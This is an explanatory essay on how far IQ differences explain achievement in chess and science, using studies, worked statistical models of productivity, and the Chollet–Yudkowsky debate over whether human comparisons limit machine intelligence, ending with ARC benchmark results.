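Chess has an unusually objective measure of success, because a player's rating depends only on results against other rated players. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. They found that reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed each correlated with chess skill at about 0.24, so each accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences between players. Numerical ability had a higher correlation, at 0.35.

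Reasoning mattered less among experienced players. Its correlation with chess skill was 0.32 among children and 0.11 among adults. In groups with an average rating of 2,000 or more, which is expert level, the correlation was −0.10, not distinguishable from zero. This seems to support Chollet, since intelligence appears to help people learn the game but not reach the top.

A correlation can also shrink because the people in a study are too alike, which statisticians call range restriction. Suppose IQ and performance in physics would correlate at 0.5 if everybody became a physicist, but only people with IQs above 135 can enter the field. Their average IQ would be about 140, the figure Agarwal and Gaule mention for physicists with doctorates. The SD of their IQs would be under 5 points instead of 15, and the correlation among them would fall to about 0.18. Each extra IQ point would still improve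 performance as much as before, but the physicists' IQs would be so similar that effort, luck and other factors would explain most of the differences in their performance.

Range restriction probably explains only part of the chess result. Within the groups of rated players, ratings had an average SD of 148, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole. The standard correction for this raises their correlation between reasoning and skill from 0.14 to 0.19, still well below the 0.32 among unrated players. But the unrated players were mostly children, and nearly all of them took a chess test instead of earning a rating in competition. So Burgoyne and colleagues could not separate the effects of age, skill and type of test.

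In *Does Chess Need Intelligence?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet measured practice as well as IQ in 57 children from chess clubs at four Oxfordshire schools. The children were interviewed about their past practice and kept practice diaries for about half a year. On a test of chess knowledge and puzzles, age and sex accounted for around 40 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding IQ raised this to about 55 per cent, and adding practice raised it to 86 per cent. Practice was the best predictor, but IQ still helped to predict scores among children who had practised equally.

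Among the 23 strongest players, all boys who played in competitions, IQ and chess rating correlated at −0.51. Boys with higher IQs had practised less (−0.44), and boys who had practised more had higher ratings (0.69). These three figures imply a correlation of about −0.32 between IQ and rating among boys with the same amount of practice, which could be chance in such a small group. Range restriction is not the main explanation, since the boys' IQs ranged from 108 to 157.

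Selecting people for their success can reverse the correlation between ability and achievement, even when ability helps everyone. Imagine nine children, one for each combination of low, medium or high ability with little, some or a lot of practice. The child with low ability and little practice has a rating of 1,000. Each step up in ability adds 100 points, and each step up in practice adds 300. All the high-ability children enter tournaments, but medium-ability children enter only if they have done at least some practice, and low-ability children only if they have done a lot.

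| Ability | Little practice | Some practice | A lot of practice | Average of all | Average of tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,600 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Medium | 1,100 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 1,400 | 1,550 |
| High | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Among all nine children, those with more ability have higher ratings on average. Among the six tournament players, those with more ability have lower ratings, because the only low-ability child who gets in has practised a lot. Each of the six would still have a higher rating with more ability and the same amount of practice.

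The reversal depends on how children get into tournaments. In the example, a gifted beginner rated 1,200 enters, while a low-ability child rated 1,300 does not. If entry depended only on ratings, and ability and practice followed bell curves, the correlation between ability and rating would shrink but stay positive.

Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the brighter boys needed less practice to reach a similar level. That would explain why they practised less, but not why their ratings were lower. Perhaps they had more interests competing for their time, or had joined the elite group because of early promise. The elite group's scores on the chess test correlated more weakly with IQ, at −0.21. When Burgoyne and colleagues left this group out of their analysis, the average correlation between full IQ tests and chess skill rose from 0.10 to 0.24.

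Except among the strongest chess players, higher scorers in all three fields tend to do better even among people already well above average, and tests that resemble the work tend to predict success best. Hard olympiad problems are closer to mathematical research than easy ones are, and numerical ability predicts chess skill better than verbal ability does.

### Graduate students in science

To avoid selecting people for their success, researchers can recruit them when they enter a field and follow their careers. *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019) followed 714 students whom SMPY had surveyed in 1992, at the start of their graduate training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at leading American universities. It examined which early differences between the students were associated with becoming a leader in these fields 25 years later. Those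 who qualified included full professors at research-intensive universities, chief executives and leaders in government.

SAT scores are a poor way to look for an effect of mathematical ability in this group, because the test's ceiling was too low for many of the students. The men had averaged 718 out of 800 on the mathematics section in high school, and 8.4 per cent of them had the maximum score (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2001, *Men and Women at Promise for Scientific Excellence*).

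Lubinski and colleagues also compared the graduate students with 756 people whom SMPY had selected at about age 13 for their mathematical ability. The graduate students had not scored higher in mathematics. The male graduate students averaged 718 and the men in the talent search 747, while the women's averages were almost equal, at 701 and 705.

The graduate students were more interested in science than the people from the talent search. On a scale of interest in investigation with an average of 50, 58 per cent of the male graduate students scored 60 or more, compared with 33 per cent of the men from the talent search. Among women the figures were 51 and 21 per cent. The graduate students also cared more about having a full-time career.

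Another difference was in tilt, the gap between a person's mathematical and verbal scores. Some men from the talent search had a tilt towards mathematics at least as strong as the typical male graduate student's. Of these, 75 per cent took a degree in mathematics or science, compared with 57 per cent of the other men from the search. Among women the figures were 51 and 28 per cent.

The graduate students answered the interest questionnaire after they had chosen science, so their training may have strengthened their interest in it. This weakens the evidence on interests more than the evidence on tilt, which comes from tests the students took in high school.

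## How ability combines with effort, training and luck

A few researchers publish far more than the rest. The statistician Alfred Lotka measured this in 1926 by counting how often each name beginning with A or B appeared in a ten-year index of chemistry papers. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) describes the pattern he found. About 60 per cent of authors had one paper, a quarter as many had two, a ninth as many had three, and so on. If this pattern held up to a maximum of 100 papers per author, the 6 per cent with ten or more would have written 45 per cent of all the papers. To take account of quality as well as volume, Lotka also counted names in a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions.

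Later researchers often fit a log-normal curve instead, in which the logarithm of a person's output follows a bell curve. Each SD then multiplies output by the same factor, so if one SD above the median means twice as many papers, two SD means four times as many. *Publish or perish* reports that this curve describes the output of more than three million authors between 1969 and 2004 well, though a curve made of two power laws also fits. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, fitted a log-normal curve to 26,876 holders of a competitive Brazilian fellowship. The median was about 68 publications, and the SD was 0.75 in natural logarithms, so each SD multiplied the count by e^0.75, or about 2.1. Everyone in that sample had at least ten articles, so a group that included people who hardly publish would be more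 unequal.

The log-normal curve fits less well at the very top. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists* (2009) found that extremely prolific authors were more common in six journals than the curve predicts.

Some of this inequality could reflect unequal time and money. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) therefore estimates how much researchers produce from given inputs, and still finds roughly tenfold differences.

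### Shockley's eight factors

William Shockley, the Nobel laureate whom Terman's search had rejected as a boy, proposed an explanation. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or speak.

He suggested that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, reproduces his list. The researcher must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, be determined enough to submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal wants. In Shockley's model, output is proportional to the product of these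 eight factors. Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at each of them produces

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6

times as much as the average researcher. If output depended on the average of the eight factors instead, the same person would produce only 1.5 times as much.

One very weak factor can cancel strengths in all the others. A researcher who is 50 per cent better than average at seven tasks but has a twentieth of the average ability to finish and write up work produces 0.85 times the average output (1.5⁷ × 0.05). A collaborator can sometimes make up for such a weakness, as Crick did for Watson's poor sense of symmetry.

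The shape of the curve doesn't show that there are eight factors, or what they are. A product of three or four factors can give much the same curve. Zener (1968) describes a typical laboratory in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years. A log-normal curve has no zeros, so under the model these people must have a publication rate that is above zero but too low to show up in that time.

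If eight factors are independent and vary equally, each accounts for an eighth of the variance in the logarithm of output and correlates with it at √(1/8), or 0.35. With only three such factors, each would account for a third of the variance and the correlation would be 0.58. IQ is not on Shockley's list of factors, but it probably helps with several that are, such as choosing a problem and recognising a result. It probably helps much less with the determination to submit a paper.

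### Ability as a minimum requirement

The threshold hypothesis is a minimum-level model, in which more ability makes no difference once a person has enough. If the minimum for physics were an IQ of 120, effort, training and luck would account for all the differences in output between physicists with IQs of 130 and 170. The stronger version of Chollet's claim requires a model like this.

*The Road to Creative Achievement* (Jauk, Benedek and Neubauer, 2013) provides a small test of the multiplicative model. The psychologists gave 297 adults an intelligence test and asked about their creative activities and achievements in eight areas, from literature and science to cooking. More intelligent people did not do creative things more often, but they achieved more, and intelligence affected how much people achieved through their creative activity. The model predicts this kind of interaction. In a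 separate analysis, the psychologists looked for a threshold in the link between intelligence and achievement and found none.

A representative sample of 297 people would include only about seven with IQs above 130, so the result can't rule out a minimum at that level. The differences that SMPY found within the top 1 per cent are better evidence against such a minimum. The two models can both be partly right. A subject may have a minimum score below which almost nobody succeeds, as Hsu and Schombert suspected for physics, while extra ability still helps everyone above it.

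### What a correlation of 0.3 implies

Ability can explain little of the difference in achievement between people in general and still make a large difference between IQs of 130 and 170. Suppose that IQ correlates at 0.3 with the logarithm of research output in a population with the usual spread of IQs, and that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve with an SD of 1.2. Shockley's model gives a similar SD, √8 × ln 1.5 = 1.15, if being one SD better at one of the eight tasks means being 50 per cent better at it. With an SD of 1.2, a person at the 90th percentile of output produces about 22 times as much as a person at the 10th.

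The effect on typical output takes four steps:

- 40 IQ points ÷ 15 = 2.67 SD of ability
- 2.67 × 0.3 = 0.8 SD of log output
- 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 in natural logarithms
- e^0.96 = 2.6

So the typical person with an IQ of 170 produces 2.6 times as much as the typical person with an IQ of 130.

Now take the chance of being among the top 1 in 1,000 producers, which requires a log output at least 3.09 SD above the average. People with an IQ of 130 are 2 SD above average in ability, so their log output is on average 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 SD above the mean. For people with an IQ of 170 it is 4.67 × 0.3 = 1.4 SD above. People with the same IQ still differ from one another, with an SD of √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954. To reach the top group, a person has to exceed the average for their own IQ by

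- (3.09 − 0.6) ÷ 0.954 = 2.61 SD at an IQ of 130, which has a probability of 0.45 per cent
- (3.09 − 1.4) ÷ 0.954 = 1.77 SD at an IQ of 170, which has a probability of 3.8 per cent

The person at 170 is therefore about 8 times as likely to reach the top group, though about 96 in 100 people at that level still miss it. IQ explains only 0.3², or 9 per cent, of the variance in log output. The share is small because most people's IQs are within 15 points of the average, and differences of that size do not change output much.

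The results depend heavily on the assumed correlation:

| Correlation | Variance explained | Typical output, 170 compared with 130 | Chance of top 1 in 1,000 at 130 | Chance at 170 | Ratio of chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.4 times | 1 in 540 | 1 in 240 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.9 times | 1 in 330 | 1 in 72 | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 2.6 times | 1 in 220 | 1 in 26 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 3.6 times | 1 in 160 | 1 in 11 | 15 |
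| 0.5 | 25% | 5.0 times | 1 in 130 | 1 in 5 | 24 |

The assumed SD of 1.2 affects only the third column. With the Brazilian figure of 0.75, a correlation of 0.3 would make typical output 1.8 times as high instead of 2.6. The chances would stay the same because they depend only on rank.

Direct estimates of the correlation between intelligence and achievement are usually 0.3 or lower. Jauk and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found 0.17 for creative achievement, and an earlier study that found 0.27 when other people rated the quality of the accomplishments. Such studies mostly cover ordinary people and minor achievements in many areas, and crude measures of achievement lower a correlation. In chess, the correlation for reasoning was about 0.24.

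SMPY's patent data suggest a higher correlation. About 1 per cent of American adults have a patent, so the threshold in this kind of model is 2.33 SD above the mean. People in the top 1 per cent of ability average about 2.67 SD above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, about 12 per cent of them would pass the threshold, which is the share SMPY found. But these children had been selected for mathematics, and their families had entered them in a talent search, so interest and background probably account for part of the difference. Correlations from 0.2 to 0.4 seem the most reasonable for research in general, and 0.5 is possible for the most mathematical fields. All these estimates assume that the relationship stays the same up to an IQ of 170, where hardly any data exist.

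The correlation would be much lower among working scientists, because their IQs vary less than the general population's. If their IQs had an SD of 6.5 points, as at Cambridge, a correlation of 0.3 in the whole population would shrink to about 0.14, and IQ would explain less than 2 per cent of the variance in their output. This may be one reason Schwartz argued, in *Research Productivity and Publication Output*, that intellectual traits do not help explain why some scholars publish more than others.

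### Hours, persistence and personality

Schwartz makes the same argument about available time. Working hours alone can't explain a fiftyfold difference between full-time researchers, since a scientist who works 60 hours a week works only 1.5 times as long as one who works 40. Hours may matter more by building skill over many years, as practice does in chess.

Persistence can have a larger effect than its place at the end of Shockley's list suggests. If a journal accepts a sound paper 30 per cent of the time, a researcher who gives up after one rejection publishes 30 per cent of her papers. If she tries up to four journals, with the same chance at each, she publishes 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. That is about 2.5 times as many, close to the gain from 40 IQ points in the example above. According to the ecologist's blog post, the person with the most grants at one university had also had the most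 applications rejected.

In their study of science graduate students, Lubinski and colleagues review earlier research in which people with outstanding achievements typically had an exceptional capacity for work. This capacity is fairly distinct from both ability and interests. The graduate students valued a full-time career more than the people from the talent search did, by 0.53 SD among men and 0.73 SD among women, but this doesn't measure how hard they worked.

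Openness to experience, which includes curiosity about ideas and a liking for art and novelty, is the personality trait most consistently linked to creative work. In the study by Jauk and colleagues, more open people did more creative things, and people who did more creative things achieved more. The researchers also cite a 45-year study in which intelligence at age 27 predicted creative achievement by age 72. Adding openness and self-confidence improved the prediction.

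### Years of training

A scientist also has to learn what others have already discovered. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, each generation needs longer to learn enough to add something new. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that Nobel laureates and great inventors at the end of the twentieth century were about eight years older when they began producing major ideas than those at its beginning. They did not make up for the late start by producing more in later life. Starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens a career that ends at 65 by almost a fifth.

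The burden limits what an able person can do alone, but it probably also makes ability more valuable, because fast learners save more time when there is more to learn. Someone who learns twice as fast saves six months on a year of material and five years on a decade of it. The most able children in the talent searches learned at least twice as much in three weeks as other gifted children. Still, much of a scientist's training is laboratory work, where even a very quick student has to wait for experiments to finish.

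Researchers can also specialise or work in teams, and Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that they increasingly do both. No member of a team needs to know everything, but each depends on colleagues for the rest. A brilliant person with poor colleagues is therefore worse off than they would be in a field that one person could master.

### Exposure and family income

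Many able children never start a scientific career. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patent records to tax records for more than a million inventors. Children whose parents were in the top 1 per cent of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Among children in New York, differences in mathematics scores at about age eight or nine accounted for less than a third of the gap in invention between those from richer and poorer families.

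Early test scores measure ability imperfectly, so ability could account for somewhat more of the gap than that. But the economists also found signs that exposure itself matters. Children who grew up around inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent in that technology. Good schools or inherited talent might make a child more inventive in general, but would not easily explain why a child raised near people working on medical devices later patented medical devices and not software. Girls were more likely to invent in a technology if women around them did, while male inventors had no such effect on them.

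The economists estimated that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families. They assumed that the additional inventors would not crowd one another out. The olympiad contestants from poor countries published less than others with the same scores, which suggests that exposure and money still matter after a talented person has been found.

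### Luck and early success

Small early advantages can grow, a process sociologists call cumulative advantage. Suppose two equally able researchers start with the same output, but one wins a grant and her output then grows 10 per cent a year faster. After twenty years, she will produce 6.7 times as much a year as the other (1.1²⁰). Cumulative advantage can also produce a log-normal curve, so the curve alone can't show whether Shockley's factors or a run of early luck made a scientist prolific. The measure of success may also create some of the inequality. 80,000 Hours' *how much do people differ in productivity* (2021) points out that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability were not, for example if everyone cited the paper that already had the most citations.

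Frota and colleagues looked for cumulative advantage by comparing researchers at different stages of their careers. They used the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has published the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has published everything. The index was about 0.4, and was 0.019 higher for each extra decade of career length. Thirty years would therefore add about 0.06, so most of the inequality was already present early in researchers' careers. This probably understates the effect of early luck, because the sample included only fellowship holders, and researchers who fell behind at the start are less likely to have won the fellowship. More prolific researchers also had more co-authors, and the data fitted the idea that publishing more attracts collaborators better than the idea that having more collaborators increases output.

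Luck also affects which of a scientist's papers succeeds. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, 2016) studied the careers of 2,887 physicists. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Scientists often have their greatest success fairly early because they publish more papers then.

However, some physicists' papers did consistently better than others'. Sinatra and colleagues explained this by modelling the citations to a paper as the product of a luck factor, which is drawn afresh for each paper, and a personal factor, Q, which stays the same throughout a career. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for estimating it:

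Q = e^(average log citations of the person's papers − average log luck)

Suppose, with invented figures, that Q has an SD of 0.5 in natural logarithms and luck has an SD of 1. Q then explains 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20 per cent, of the variance in the success of single papers. If everyone writes 50 papers, luck mostly averages out, and Q explains 93 per cent of the variance in people's average success. But Q explains only a little over half of the variance in the success of each person's best paper, which is what matters for a great discovery. Luck can therefore determine who makes a great discovery among scientists whose usual work is equally good.

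The formula for Q uses only past citations, so a scientist could have a high Q because of a famous laboratory, a fashionable topic or well-known co-authors rather than talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model that leaves out talent could also explain why some scientists have many highly cited papers. In the model's simplest form, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references in them, so papers that already have citations tend to gain more. This form does not fit the physicists' data, but the paper proposes an extended version that does.

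Q also may not be constant. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) points out that the Q model describes differences between people, not changes within a career, and adds to the model periods when a person's work does much better than usual. A hot streak might come from a good idea or a productive partnership, which an IQ test at 13 could not predict.

### Do the other factors dominate?

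If "bottleneck" means whatever explains why some people achieve more than others, the other factors together clearly outweigh IQ. IQ has a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.4 with log output, so it explains 4 to 16 per cent of the variance. The remaining 84 to 96 per cent includes effort, personality, training, exposure and luck, as well as errors in measuring both IQ and output. No single one of these necessarily matters more than IQ. If eight independent factors contributed equally, each would explain 12.5 per cent, which is within the range for IQ. Practice explained more than IQ among the Oxfordshire chess players, but there is no comparable measurement for science.

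The answer changes if "bottleneck" means anything that would raise achievement if there were more of it. In a purely multiplicative model, no factor is a bottleneck in the strict sense, because improving any of them by 50 per cent raises output by 50 per cent. But the absolute gain depends on the other factors. A trained scientist with a post and a good problem might produce 10 papers, and multiplying that by 2.6 adds 16. The same multiplication adds only 0.16 for someone whose circumstances allow a tenth of a paper. Chollet's view that the environment holds people back therefore fits gifted people who never receive the training or meet the right problem, but it fits established scientists less well, because they already have much of what the others lack.

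Even for established scientists, the factor of 2.6 may not be the effect of extra intelligence alone. It comes from a correlation, so it includes any help high scorers get from their families and schools. Errors in the tests, on the other hand, lower the estimate by making ability look less important than it is. Comparing siblings with IQs of 130 and 170 would be cleaner, but such pairs are too rare for anyone to have studied many of them.

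## Whether differences between people say anything about machines

Chollet reasons that a machine with a superhuman brain would achieve little more than a clever person, because people with exceptional IQs achieve little more than other clever people. The studies of gifted children and olympiad contestants cast doubt on that premise. Even if people with IQs of 130 and 170 did equally well, they would all have human brains, so their achievements wouldn't show how much a machine without one could achieve.

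Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this objection in the reply that MIRI published in 2017. An observation supports a theory only when it would be less likely if the theory were false. Yudkowsky imagines a mind 100 times larger and a million times faster than that of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his speed and range. Such a mind might transform science, or it might get nowhere. Either way, the real von Neumann would have achieved about what he did, so we can't use his career to predict which would happen.

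That goes a little too far. If extra ability brought no benefit between 130 and 170, we could reasonably expect little benefit just above 170. That expectation weakens as we move further from the cases we have seen. So the strength of Chollet's inference depends on how much of the range of possible minds people cover.

### One design with small variations

Yudkowsky argues from genetics that people cover very little of that range. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half of all people carried each one. Only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would have the full set. The genes would so rarely produce the ability that natural selection would favour them only weakly, and the ability would rarely spread. Complex abilities therefore depend on genes that almost everybody has. Einstein may have had an unusually good version of the ordinary human brain, but he can't have had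 an entirely new mental ability.

Engineers don't face this restriction. They can give a machine more hardware, run it faster or replace the design altogether.

According to the genetic argument, people's brains can differ only so much in design. But small differences can still cause large differences in performance, just as a blocked fuel pipe makes one car perform much worse than another of the same model.

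### The comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky also applies Chollet's reasoning to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. If the limits of the best human minds were the limits of any mind, the limits of the best chimpanzees should have shown that no human could walk on the Moon. Chollet also claims that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky replies that this trouble should have stopped humans from becoming cleverer than chimpanzees.

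Chollet could reply that rockets come from civilisation. He writes that a clever person raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape", and people built no rockets for almost all of the 200,000 years that Boaz says our species has existed. But chimpanzees raised in human homes haven't learned engineering. Building rockets required both a human brain and a human culture, and only human brains have produced such a culture.

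The comparison shows that differences within one kind of mind don't always limit what another kind can do. It doesn't show that another step of the same size is possible, or that a machine would take it quickly. Our ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years, and Yudkowsky infers from this that each increase was worth more than the one before. However, natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, so the returns to scientific research could have followed a different pattern.

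### How wide the human range is

Scott Alexander examines how wide the range of human intelligence is in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, also from 2017. Yudkowsky pictures a scale on which mice are far below chimpanzees, while an average person and Einstein are almost level. A machine that improved steadily might then go from average to Einstein in a day. Alexander found this convincing until he saw data collected by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

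Grace suggests that people differ so much because of harmful mutations. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so many brains work less well than the shared design allows. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that is weak evidence of how hard the machine would be to improve. If she is right, someone with an IQ of 170 may mainly have fewer small faults than someone with an IQ of 130. Comparing the two would show how much harm the faults do, but almost nothing about what a new design could add.

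Alexander doubts that this is enough, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He considers whether people play chess with only a fraction of their brainpower. Catching a ball takes a lot of fast computation, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares the brain to a powerful computer that runs only Minecraft, so its owner has to build a calculator out of blocks. Strong chess players might use more of their brain's computing power.

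A program can also be superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others, so that its overall results fall within the human range. Alexander is surprised that this would happen so often.

Finally, Alexander asks whether the range of human intelligence is as wide as it looks. In one sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. He says the gap between the largest and smallest human brains is about equal to the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. By his figures, the first gap is 450 cubic centimetres and the second is at least 550. He also admits that brain size is a very weak measure of intelligence.

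A wide range of human intelligence would help Chollet in one way, because comparisons between people would cover more of the scale. But the evidence for a wide range is that people perform very differently, which fits poorly with his view that ability stops mattering. Alexander also worries that if evolution moved humans so far beyond other animals in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up.

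### Go in three days

Yudkowsky's best example of a machine that passed the whole human range is AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind. It started with only the rules of Go and became much better than any person after three days of playing against itself. No human, however gifted, could have reinvented centuries of Go strategy alone and beaten the masters. Yudkowsky adds that humanity also learned without a teacher. He sees no strong reason why a more general program couldn't surpass human understanding of science in the same way.

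By DeepMind's count, AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in those three days. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, so the program had about 27 lifetimes of practice and didn't need to learn more from each game than a person does. Go also suits this kind of practice because its rules are complete, a computer can simulate every move, and each game has a clear winner, whereas a cancer researcher can't run millions of trials in a few days.

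Mathematics is the field most like Go, because others can check a proof. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the amateur Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. ChatGPT supplied the main idea, which leading mathematicians verified.

In 2017 Yudkowsky questioned the idea that a superhuman machine couldn't solve protein folding, the problem of how a chain of amino acids takes its shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict most protein structures well, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. Machines can outperform human experts outside games, at least where they can practise easily or where people have already collected the data.

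Skill at one game may not carry over to the next. In Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues point out that small changes to a game's design can defeat a program that was superhuman at the original. AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can surpass the best human at a game, but a program that also moved easily between fields would need more than that skill.

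Boaz, who is more sympathetic to Chollet, thinks science speeds up because it keeps producing better tools for science, as when quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. This doesn't require a machine that resembles a genius. He thinks treating algorithms as a new species is as unhelpful as treating the weather as a god once was. If he is right, that undermines both Chollet's comparison with gifted people and Yudkowsky's with chimpanzees.

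A chess game described by Yudkowsky suggests that Boaz's larger population of average minds would add less through numbers alone than one might expect. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum, led by four chess masters. But this was a single game, and people in a forum coordinate badly, so simulated minds might do better.

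### An upper bound on efficiency

Chollet has since given a different reason to expect little from a better brain. It builds on his 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. In an interview quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he says that skill is the output of this process. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero may be less intelligent than a child who plays Go decently after twenty games, despite its enormous skill at the game. *On a measure of intelligence* questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to such efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it.

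In a later post, Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Towell takes this to mean that people are already close to an upper bound on this efficiency. If so, a machine could be only slightly more intelligent than we are.

Such a bound wouldn't limit achievement much. Suppose skill equals efficiency multiplied by experience, and people reach 80 per cent of the greatest possible efficiency. A perfect learner would gain only 1.25 times as much skill as a person from the same experience. But a machine only as efficient as a person could gain 1,000 times as much skill from 1,000 times the experience, until there was nothing left to learn. Chollet answers that tools already give people most of the speed and memory that machines have.

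Most people also seem unlikely to be near the bound. In the summer programmes for talented youth, children who scored 700 on the SAT learned at least twice as fast as those who scored 500. Since nobody can exceed the bound, the children who scored 500 were at most half as efficient as possible. They were themselves in the top 1 in 200, so an average child would be even further from the bound. Weeks of teaching are only a rough measure of experience in Chollet's sense, and the faster children may have known more at the start. But if average people were at 80 per cent of the bound, nobody could be more than 1.25 times as efficient as they are.

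Towell objects that human minds are efficient only at the kinds of problems our ancestors faced. He bases this on the "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet used in 2017 to deny that general intelligence exists. The theorem is a poor basis for either claim because it gives every conceivable world equal weight, and in nearly all of those worlds events have no pattern.

Yudkowsky uses coin flips to show how a method can be general in a world that has patterns. A predictor can start without knowing whether a coin is biased and estimate the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of 151 ÷ 227, or about two thirds. This method works for a coin with any bias, whereas a predictor that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is right only for coins with that bias. A person is more general still, because they would also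 notice if heads and tails alternated. Chollet and Towell therefore need evidence about the problems that exist in our world, which the theorem does not provide.

Towell does have such evidence. He argues that people can consider only about seven things at once, while the shape of a protein depends on thousands of interactions. Writing everything down doesn't fully solve this. Five hundred variables form 124,750 pairs, and a group of seven contains only 21 of them, so someone who took seven variables at a time would need at least 5,941 groups to look at every pair once. Patterns that involve many variables together would be even harder to find, but AlphaFold can find them. This suggests there is room for improvement somewhere, even if it isn't in learning from few examples.

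Some apparent weaknesses of the human mind come from the difficulty of the problem. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) points out that people are good at spotting the shortest route through a network and terrible at finding the longest, and claims that the two tasks are basically the same for a computer. That is true in a network without loops, but in general the longest route that never visits a place twice is far harder to find than the shortest, for computers too.

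Other people draw a similar conclusion from the economy. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* describes the view that additional intelligence brings less and less benefit, which would explain why very capable AI has changed daily life so little. But regulation or other bottlenecks could also explain this, so we can't conclude from it that minds are close to a limit.

### What the ARC scores show

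Chollet also designed a test of this efficiency, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, it measures how quickly a system learns new skills on tasks it hasn't seen. In the original version, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and has to apply that rule to another grid.

Towell counts the results as support for Chollet, because people scored about 85 per cent and AI systems much less. They no longer support him, because AI systems have caught up. The Decoder reports that a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 model matched human performance, and in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name scored 97.5 per cent. Chollet had already played down the first version of the test, writing in a post quoted by Willison that passing it shows "rather little" about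 how close a system is to human intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out. When it came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1 per cent, and Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Less than six months later, in September, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's newest model, run with the foundation's standard software.

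The same model scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing its working context. Much of the gap between 62.7 and 100 per cent therefore came from how the model kept track of what it had seen. The ARC score doesn't separate memory from intelligence, although Chollet treats them as distinct.

At least for small puzzle games, these results contradict Togelius and his colleagues' broad claim that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen. They don't show that such a model could master a long open-ended game, let alone a new science. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people often confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

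The scores are almost no evidence about the upper bound. People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, so the test has the same defect as an IQ test that stops at 160, and it could not show that a learner was ten times as efficient as a person. eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years* quotes Chollet's view that AGI hasn't arrived while people can still find problems that "humans can do and AI cannot". That standard also counts only the tasks where people are ahead. To test the bound, researchers would have to count the examples or moves each solver needs, without capping scores at the human level.

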